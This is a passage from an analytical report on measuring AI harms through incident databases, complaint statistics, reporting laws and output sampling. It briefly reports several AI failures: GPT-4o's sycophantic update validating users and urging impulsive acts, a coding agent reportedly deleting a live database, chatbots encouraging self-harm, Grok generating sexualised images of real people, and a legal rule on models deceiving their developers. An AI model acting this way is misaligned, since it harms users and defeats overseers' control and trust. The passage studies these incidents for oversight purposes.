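Researchers can then add labels from fixed categories, like the controlled vocabularies used for human rights case files. One of the AIID's two main schemes describes the harm, and the other describes the system's purpose, technology and likely technical failure, with each label marked as known or potential. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reported that the database had more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had labels from the first scheme and 188 from the second. A search for a shared technical cause using these labels would therefore have missed about three quarters of the incidents.

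### One fault in 40 places

Suppose 40 councils use the same AI system to assess applications for a 60-euro winter heating payment. The system misreads one bank's statements, so each council wrongly refuses 250 people. The table compares this fault with 12 unrelated AI faults that each harm one person.

| What is counted | The heating payment fault | The 12 unrelated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 12 |
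| Deployments affected | 40 | 12 |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 12 |

A database that counts faults will make the unrelated faults look like the bigger problem, although the heating payment fault harmed more than 800 times as many people. It is useful to count faults, councils and people separately, because an engineer has one fault to fix, the supplier has 40 councils to warn, and somebody owes money to 10,000 people.

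There is no agreed rule for choosing between these counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs across many people or deployments is one incident or many. AIID editors proposed a partial solution in 2022, defining a *variant* as an incident with the same causes and AI system as one already in the database, and similar harms. Under this definition, the first council's refusals could be the incident and the other 39 councils' refusals its variants.

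That would keep related cases together, but only if somebody knows they are related. Each council sees 250 disappointed applicants, and a local newspaper that interviews one of them may not know which company supplied the software. Paeth and colleagues found the same difficulty with self-driving cars, because reports of separate crashes often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish their causes. One AIID entry covers an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

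Counting harms instead of database entries can change the apparent trend as well as the total. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which their software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

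Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individuals, and three described safety tests in which nobody was at risk. The other three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and presumably contributed most of the estimated harms. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure measures how much more often chatbots behaved this way.

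### Harms without clear boundaries

Some harms have no obvious beginning or end. Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm entered the process. They also found it hard to say when the harm ended, since some families went into debt and authorities took some children into care. The AIID has one entry for the scandal, but an editor could reasonably have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident.

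Other harms may be visible only in data from many people. According to one entry, YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election result. No single viewer was clearly harmed, and none could have discovered the difference from their own screen. The editors include such cases but say they are among the hardest to compare with others.

Missing information is a more general problem. Customers may modify a system after buying it, and operators may lose or destroy the logs. Coders applying the AIID's harm labels also disagree when information is missing, and attempts to resolve this have reduced the disagreement but not eliminated it. A legal duty to report would help when companies know facts they don't publish, but not when nobody kept the records.

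### The study of 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines entries from three public databases to look for patterns in how AI harms children. It uses 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (a repository of AI incidents and controversies) and 47 from the AIID. To qualify, an incident had to involve AI materially, affect someone under 18 and have a report detailed enough to classify.

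After a pilot, two team members independently coded each remaining incident and then resolved their disagreements. They recorded one harm to the individual child, one wider harm and one main failure, choosing the failure most directly connected to the harm. These were the results for failures:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
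| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Behaviour of the model itself | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The most common failure, with 398 incidents, was deploying a system in a setting where it violated expectations about safety or suitability for children. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Malicious use accounted for 228 incidents, breaches of rules for 227, and designs that encouraged too much trust or emotional attachment for 146. Only 47 were mainly due to a model making something up.

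Sexualised depictions of children were the most common individual harm, with 316 incidents, and sexual exploitation accounted for another 131. Together they make up a third of the collection. By contrast, sexual violence was among the harms least likely to reach the truth commissions' files. Journalists readily report fake nude images at a school, and the images can prove what happened without a victim having to describe it. But a girl's case won't be in the databases if she never learns that such an image of her exists, or tells nobody about it.

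Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate the most commonly documented harms to children. Some of their cases support this well. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make nude images of classmates who had never used it, so safeguards for the app's users could not have protected them. In the United States, a 14-year-old killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A test that examines one reply at a time could miss an attachment that develops over months.

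The third example shows how much an incident's classification depends on the coding rule. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team attributes the incident's severity to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response. They still coded it as a reliability failure, so it appears in the table as a failure of the model.

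Agreement between coders was also limited. On a random sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. By the usual convention, only scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional.

The finding that deployment failures outnumber misuse is more reliable than those scores suggest. The coders had most trouble distinguishing inappropriate deployment from rule-breaking, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair fall in the same row of the table, so confusing them would not change the totals. Errors in coding sexualisation and exploitation could change the totals, because the team coded 138 of those incidents as inappropriate deployment, 78 as rule-breaking and 100 as malicious use. But even if all 216 incidents coded as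 inappropriate deployment or rule-breaking were counted as misuse instead, deployment failures would still outnumber misuse by 563 to 513.

The small share of incidents attributed to model failures is less certain. A journalist can easily find out that a company opened its chatbot to 13-year-olds, but can rarely inspect how the model was trained. Some incidents in the first row may have had a technical cause that no report mentioned.

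Reliance on news coverage also limits the data. The databases draw mostly on English-language sources, and the team did not record each incident's country. Every account comes from an adult or an institution, such as a reporter or regulator, rather than from the child. Dependence on a chatbot often develops gradually and in private, so it seldom becomes a news story, and its low count is weak evidence that it is rare.

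The researchers also didn't record which company made or deployed each system. The 398 cases of inappropriate deployment could come from hundreds of products or mostly from a few. Without that information, the study can show that similar failures recur but not whether they share a cause.

### Matching reports and cataloguing agents

Editors of the AIID link new reports to existing incidents by hand, which becomes slower as the database grows. Russo and colleagues tried to automate the search for possible matches. Their software converts the text of the new report and of each known incident into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the incidents by similarity to the report. An editor can start with the top results instead of searching the whole database.

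The study used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The best model put the right incident among its top three for 98.2 per cent of the test reports, compared with 58.4 per cent for a conventional search based on shared words. When the software had only a report's title, the figure fell to 77.2 per cent.

These results are impressive for finding duplicates, which is a different task from finding patterns. Two articles about the bear repellent will mention the same warehouse and spray. Two councils' reports of the heating payment fault might have little in common except a rejected application, and many applications are rejected for other reasons. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing wording may miss causes and technical features the reports don't describe. Their test also used reports that already belonged to an incident, so it did not measure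 how well the software recognises a new incident.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) records more about causes, but it covers only AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a company's database. It collected 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Each record needs a supporting source and quotation. A campaign counts once however many victims it has, but a security weakness and a later attack that exploits it can have separate records. The registry separates real harm, such as a coding agent reportedly deleting a live database on the platform Replit, from a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work.

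About 38 per cent of the records involve real harm, but this percentage depends on what the registry collects and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. Only five of the 285 records of reported weaknesses and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the overall percentage will fall even if agents become more dangerous. The percentage also depends on which sources are included. Among generative systems whose agent took the harmful or risky action itself, the share with real harm was 24 per cent, but it rose to 40 per cent when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten largest sources.

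The registry is more useful for showing what safety tests leave out. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents, contains only attacks. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. Others can check their sources and merging decisions, which matters more than usual because one curator made or settled the initial labels and the second reviewer could see them.

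### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports in an incident database depends on how much a system is used, how often its use causes harm, and what share of the harms are reported. Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and 2 per cent of the harms are entered in the database. The database gains 20 entries. If it gains 60 the next year, the chatbot may have become three times as dangerous, or the press may have covered three times as many of the harms. Use may also have grown sixfold while the risk per use halved.

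The share of harms that get reported probably changes over time. Press interest in a subject can rise suddenly after a prominent lawsuit. The databases' methods also change, and the AIID has used a public leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm.

By 2026 public databases listed thousands of AI incidents. The total is a minimum because it includes only reported events, and it can't show that AI has become more harmful. Companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes, so researchers usually can't calculate an incident rate.

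Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the trends in harm and in use separately, then comparing them. If reporting is equally incomplete in both years, the error largely cancels out. They also recommend giving no answer when the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. This is a sensible way to use poor data, but reporting was probably not steady in their own example, which concerns chatbots and suicide in 2024 and 2025. A regulator that knew how many people used each system could run much stronger tests.

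### What the law requires companies to report

Legally required reports could fill some of these gaps, because companies know things that journalists don't. The European Union's AI Act and two American state laws set different triggers for reporting. The last column shows how they apply to the heating payment fault.

| Trigger | What has to happen | Would it cover the heating payment fault? |
|---|---|---|
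| "Serious incident" (EU) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Perhaps, as a breach of rights |
| "Widespread infringement" (EU) | A breach of laws protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across several member states | Only if it crossed borders |
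| "Critical safety incident" (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk | No |

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so near misses don't count. Losing 60 euros is not serious harm to one applicant's property. The losses from the 10,000 refusals total 600,000 euros, but they can be counted together only if the refusals are a single incident. A lawyer could argue instead that wrongly refusing a benefit breaches a fundamental right, in which case the size of the loss would not matter. Companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

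Widespread infringement comes closest to a legal definition of a pattern. One version covers harm to people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach took place or the company is based. Another covers infringements with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, that one operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. Like the European Court of Human Rights' definition of a practice, this second version requires the breaches to be connected. The 10,000 refusals would not qualify under either version if all 40 councils were in one country, though a smaller number spread across three countries might.

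The American laws would not cover the fault. They apply only to developers of the most advanced models, and California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The final version of New York's bill adopts the same definition. The laws do cover one kind of warning before harm occurs, a model deceiving its developer outside a test. Developers must normally report to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

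Not all of these duties apply in December 2026. California's has been in force since January, but New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that assesses benefit claims counts as high-risk, so its suppliers probably don't have to report incidents yet.

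Sources differ on which other countries require AI incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates as of November 2025. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York had one for AI. The sources may define a mandate differently, since China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which need not involve an incident.

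Even mandatory reports may do little to reveal patterns if nobody can compare them. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems will go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models will go to the European AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports.

### Near misses and minor harms

Some researchers want companies to report every incident, including near misses and minor harms. The main argument, set out by Sidhu and colleagues, is that a harm can look insignificant in each case but be severe in total. The main objection is the work involved. If the heating payment supplier filed one report per applicant, an official would have to read 10,000 forms, mixed with forms about unrelated mistakes, and serious cases could wait longer.

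Better automated monitoring would reduce the work but wouldn't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A monitor can detect that a service has stopped working, but it is less likely to detect that a service is wrongly refusing people while otherwise working normally.

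Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. They distinguish the systems by seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The most important choice is the system's purpose. A system designed for learning depends on people admitting mistakes, for which they may be punished under a system designed for accountability. Few systems serve both purposes well, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need more than one system.

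In aviation, the regulator doesn't run the voluntary reporting scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration leaves it to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity, so pilots have less reason to hide a near miss. Their reports can reveal an unknown hazard, but NASA warns that they can't be used to estimate how often such events happen, as Kumar and colleagues note. News coverage has the same limitation.

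Coverage improves when several groups can report. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator, through one central system and at least ten others. AI reporting is unlikely to come close to that figure, because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a wrong decision by software. But applicants, council staff and the supplier would each know something different about the heating payments. Many AI companies still have no form for users to report harm.

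When one fault causes many small harms, recurrence would be a better trigger for reporting than severity. The supplier could file one report when the same fault appeared in several deployments, listing the number of councils, people refused and total applications. If the 40 councils had handled 500,000 applications, an official could see from that one report that the fault affected 2 per cent of them. Near misses could go to a separate voluntary scheme without penalties. The supplier would still need someone to compare complaints from the 40 councils and notice that they all involved the same bank.

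## Individual reports tested against the population exposed

If one bank's customers file most of the complaints about the heating payments, an official can suspect a shared fault before anyone inspects the software. But the official also needs to know how many applicants use that bank. Dai and colleagues designed a test that compares a group's complaints with the group's size, using reports about a single system, such as a lender's software or a vaccine. The test would not work on a catalogue such as the AI Incident Database, which covers many systems and so has no single exposed population.

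### Two shares and their ratio

Suppose the bank's customers are 10 per cent of the applicants but file 60 per cent of the complaints. Their share of the reports, s, is six times their share of the exposed population, p. The ratio s / p measures how over-represented they are. The test is whether this ratio exceeds a threshold, β (beta), that the investigators choose.

A group can be over-represented because the system harms its members more often or because they complain more readily. Writing out the two shares and rearranging them helps to separate these explanations:

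s / p = (group's reports / all reports) ÷ (people in the group / everyone exposed)

s / p = (group's reports / people in the group) ÷ (all reports / everyone exposed)

The second line divides the group's reports per person by the average for everyone. Reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by reports per harm, so:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting rate

*Relative risk* is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The *relative reporting rate* is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number of reports per harm. Reports include mistaken ones, so this rate can be high because harmed members of the group are more likely to complain or because unharmed members are.

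If investigators can assume an upper limit on the relative reporting rate, they can calculate a minimum relative risk from a group's over-representation. For example, if no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 has a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4.

The same formula explains why the danger to women did not show in the reports from the invented prison service. Women faced 2.5 times the average risk of assault but reported it only 0.4 times as readily as the average victim. Because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, they were not over-represented in the reports.

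Investigators can therefore support a finding of harm if they know how much more readily, at most, a group complains than others do. To find that the group is safe, they would also need to know that it doesn't complain less readily than others.

### A score for each group

Complaints arrive one at a time, and investigators want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Dai and colleagues tried three versions of their test and found that one based on betting gave the best balance of speed and reliability. It accumulates evidence like the running score for Harold Shipman's patients, but for many groups at once.

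Each group starts with a score of 1. Before each report arrives, the software uses the earlier reports to choose a stake, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the group's score by 1 + λ(1 − βp) if the report comes from the group, and by 1 − λβp if it doesn't.

If a group makes up 10 per cent of the exposed population and β is 2, the test checks whether the group files more than 20 per cent of the reports. With a stake of 1, each report from the group multiplies the group's score by 1.8, and each other report multiplies it by 0.8. After five reports, three of them from the group, the score would be 1.8³ × 0.8², or about 3.7.

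If the group's true share of reports is exactly 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The test is then like a fair game, in which a gambler breaks even on average. If the true share is lower, the gambler loses on average.

Investigators can check the score after every report without raising the error rate because of a result called Ville's inequality. Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with one pound and stops as soon as he has ten. If he reached ten pounds more than a tenth of the time, he would finish with more than one pound on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The chance that he ever reaches ten pounds is therefore at most one in ten, however long he plays.

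Testing more groups creates more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. With 29 groups and a total error rate of 10 per cent, a Bonferroni correction requires each group's score to reach 29 / 0.1, or 290. Each group then has at most one chance in 290 of a false alarm, and the 29 chances add up to at most one in ten.

The correction requires few extra reports because each report multiplies the score. If half of all reports came from the group in the example, a full stake would typically raise its score by 20 per cent per report, and the score would reach 290 after about 31 reports. Testing ten times as many groups would raise the threshold to 2,900, which the score would reach after only about 13 more reports.

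The other two versions count each group's reports and compare the count with the number expected at the limit, plus a margin for chance. One uses a wide margin that is valid for any number of reports. The other uses a narrower margin and usually flags a group sooner, but its error rate is only approximate when there are few reports.

### Myocarditis after vaccination

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Patients can report voluntarily, and manufacturers and health professionals have reporting duties. Dai and colleagues applied the test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set the total error rate at 10 per cent.

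They chose a β of 2 on the assumption that unharmed people in any group would file at most twice as many reports per person as the population as a whole. Mistaken reports alone could then not explain an over-representation above 2. They also tried higher values. The table shows how many reports of myocarditis the betting test needed before it flagged each group, with the date in 2021:

| Group | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
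|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29 | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 241 (8 May) | 259 (11 May) | 302 (15 May) |

The boys flagged on 8 May must mostly have been 16 or 17, because the vaccine was not yet available to younger children. With a β of 2, the narrow-margin version flagged the young men after 34 reports and the wide-margin version after 69. The order in which reports arrived also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

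The American regulator added a warning about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets in June 2021, three months after the test would have flagged young men. That gap overstates the test's advantage, because the researchers already knew which symptom to examine. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have alerted an investigator in early 2021. Without such a tip, an investigator would have had to monitor many symptoms at once. Testing 1,000 symptoms in the same 29 groups would raise the threshold from 290 to 290,000. If the score had kept growing at the same pace, the test would have needed about 135 reports of myocarditis, a number VAERS reached between 20 April and 8 May, still before the official warning.

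The flag also doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they might be over-represented among the reports. VAERS monitoring usually compares reports with the historical rate of an illness, which addresses this problem but doesn't usually allow for differences in reporting. An investigator needs both comparisons, and then a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

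### Simulated complaints about mortgages

For the second trial, Dai and colleagues used records of American mortgage applications from 2019. The news organisation The Markup had already found racial disparities in these records, even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers selected about 183,000 applicants whom three large lenders had refused. They defined harm as refusing someone whose debts were low relative to their income, and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age.

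There was no collection of complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated one. In their first scenario, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10 per cent of those in the worst financial position. In the second, everyone complained. The third reversed the first, so that most complaints came from people whom the lender had better reasons to refuse. The table shows the average number of complaints before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets:

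| β | Mostly well-founded complaints | Everyone complains | Mostly weak complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In every scenario, the first groups flagged faced a much higher risk on average. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test at least 11 times slower, and when most complaints were well founded, it flagged no group in one of 100 runs. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it if the test flags groups quickly.

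These results are better than the formula guarantees. In the third scenario, one group filed 2.7 times the average number of complaints per harm. With a β of 1.8, the formula guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 1.8 / 2.7, or 0.67, so the test could flag groups with below-average risk. The test succeeded because of how risk and complaints happened to be distributed among these applicants, and it might do worse on another lender's data.

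The scenarios also left out the most worrying possibility, that people in a harmed group complain less because they distrust the lender or expect nobody to listen. In the trial, whether applicants complained depended only on their finances, so Black and white applicants in the same financial position were equally likely to complain.

Both trials relied on information that investigators may not have. Investigators have to decide in advance what counts as harm and which groups to test. They need to know each group's share of the exposed population and which groups each complainant belongs to, and they have to assume a limit on how much reporting differs between groups. Small groups take longer to flag than large ones with the same relative risk. If a system harms everyone equally, no group is over-represented among complainants, however many people are harmed.

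### When people who are harmed complain less

To measure how readily people complain, researchers need a list of victims that doesn't depend on complaints. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had such lists for nine companies that had faced American consumer-protection cases. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), he compared the companies' customer records with the complaints about them. He knew each person's postal area but not their race, so he used the area's racial make-up instead.

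The table shows the results for each part of the formula in majority-Black areas, relative to a national average of 1. The last column is the complaint rate divided by the victim rate.

| Case | Victims per resident | Complaints per resident | Implied relative reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2.62 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 2.85 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
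| PHLG (money transfers to impostors) | 2.20 | 2.45 | 1.11 |

In the Platinum case, residents of these areas were almost three times as likely as average to be victims, but victims there were about half as likely to complain. A test with β set to 1.5 would have missed them.

After accounting for income, education and other differences between areas, Raval estimated that the ratio of complaints to victims would be 61 per cent lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents. The equivalent figure for Hispanic residents was 43 per cent. He doubts that the gap arose because people didn't know how to complain, since it persisted among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and so had a strong reason to find out. Distrust of government doesn't seem to explain it either, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed a similar gap. He finds limited evidence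 that a wider sense of exclusion from society was responsible.

Raval proposes giving more weight to complaints from areas that complain less. His estimates imply roughly double weight for areas where most residents are Black. That would bring the Platinum complaint rate close to the victim rate, but it would raise the PHLG rate to about 4.9, more than twice the true figure. Most PHLG complaints had gone to the money-transfer companies instead of public agencies, which may explain the difference. A weight that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong for one system, and there is little reason to assume that a weight from payday-loan fraud would suit complaints about a chatbot.

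Repeated reports of the same problem offer another way to estimate reporting rates. If several residents report one fallen tree, the first report establishes that the tree is there, and how quickly others follow shows how readily people in that area report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to find large differences in reporting between neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago, which corresponded to social and economic differences. The method could work for a software bug that many users encounter, but not for a refused loan, which usually only the applicant can report. It also reveals nothing about victims of sexual violence who tell nobody.

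### Resolving complaints or looking for patterns

Collecting complaints doesn't ensure that anybody compares them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Analysts monitor VAERS for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and if they find one, they may begin a study or issue a warning. The CFPB sends each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond.

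A customer with a wrong bank charge is probably better served by the CFPB's system, since someone has to answer them. But a bank could answer 1,000 customers individually without fixing the cause of the charge, much as the Australian government did with successful Robodebt appeals. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the CFPB's data, so the limitation is in how officials use the complaints.

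Dai, Raji and colleagues write that they know of no further enforcement or legislation resulting from findings from the CFPB database. This probably understates the database's influence, because the CFPB also contributes complaints to Consumer Sentinel, the database used in Raval's study. Raval says policymakers use such complaints to decide whether companies are breaking the law.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents this kind of reporting as a first step towards using data to judge AI regulation. To test whether any group is over-represented in the reports, governments would also need to collect figures on who uses each system.

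### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, user complaints helped lead OpenAI to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished the two-day release on Friday 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

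VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before the release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it.

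OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked one reply, so a company that counts only ratings could mistake a harmful pattern for a popular feature. Users helped expose the problem by posting their conversations online, where they could compare examples and see that the model was praising everybody.

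Dai, Raji and colleagues think likes and reposts on Twitter roughly combined the complaints. Sycophancy suited social media because it affected many kinds of user and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not prompt as quick a response. The cause was harder to identify because some cases had begun weeks before the update. Each account also read as one family's story, which may have made a common problem easier to overlook.

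Other harms are even less likely to attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. A complaint database could reveal the pattern by treating each postcode as a group, but only if the applicants suspected the score and knew where to complain.

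Searching ordinary posts can reveal some changes before they become news. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, or becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. But these posts describe emotional use, which is not always harmful, and Reddit users tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and more of them are male. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, so the increase doesn't measure how many users became attached.

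A test that divided users by age or sex might have missed the April update, because the update seems to have affected users of all kinds. Investigators can also group users by product version, just as they could group vaccine recipients by batch. If a company gave a new version to 10 per cent of its users and they filed 40 per cent of the complaints, their share of complaints would be four times their share of users. This comparison would require a slower release than the two days OpenAI took.

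### Coordinated complaints and missing demographics

Any public database is seriously vulnerable to organised complaints. Suppose a group with 10 per cent of the users files ten of 100 genuine complaints. Thirteen false ones would raise its share above 20 per cent, enough to exceed a β of 2, though flagging the group would require more evidence. False complaints could also hide a real pattern. If a harmed group files 30 of 100 complaints, 51 false ones from other people would reduce its share to just under 20 per cent. The test assumes that reports are independent, and a campaign violates that assumption.

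Organised complaints aren't necessarily false. A patients' group that encourages injured women to report may correct years of silence, but it also raises their reporting rate relative to other groups, so their over-representation in the reports becomes weaker evidence of higher risk. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that manipulation and low participation could make reports unusable, and think only a working system will show how serious the problem is. They suggest checking a subset of the reports. If investigators chose that subset at random within each group, they could estimate the share of false complaints and correct for it, but they still wouldn't know how many harmed people hadn't reported.

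Missing demographic information is harder to fix. Dai and colleagues had no usable VAERS data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test whether myocarditis affected some ethnic groups more. Their figures for the vaccinated population gave age and sex separately, so they estimated the number of young men by multiplying the share who were young by the share who were male. That is accurate only if men made up the same proportion of vaccinated people at every age.

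AI companies often don't know their users' race, and many users would object to being asked. Postal areas can stand in for race, as in Raval's study, but they don't show which residents of a mixed area a system harmed. Language, country and product version are less intrusive to record and may be enough to find some faults, but they won't reveal discrimination against a group spread evenly across them.

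A company that runs its own complaints database can check complaints against its records and knows how many people use each version, but it may ignore or conceal an embarrassing result. A charity or regulator has less reason to do so, but usually can't calculate any group's share of the users. An outside body could collect the complaints if the law required the company to supply the user numbers.

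## Samples of AI outputs and controlled comparisons

People who don't know they were harmed don't file complaints. Researchers can look for such harm by sampling an AI system's outputs or searching its conversations. They can also give the system pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, to learn what changes its answers.

### Grok's images of real people

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos that others had posted. Grok replied through its own public account, so outsiders could collect the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in The New York Times, reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The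 newspaper used two AI models to look for sexualised women in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. With the help of AI, it found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of which probably showed children. It then multiplied both shares by the total number of images, about 4.6 million, to estimate that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded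 X with millions of sexualized images*.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, analysed another 20,000 images, collected from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to record the apparent sex and age of anyone in each image, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The table gives each result as a share of all the images, including those without people.

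| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Sexualised, or in minimal attire | 65% | not given | 53% |
| Women only | about 40% | at least 41% | 43% |
| Children only | 0.5% | not given | 0.15% |

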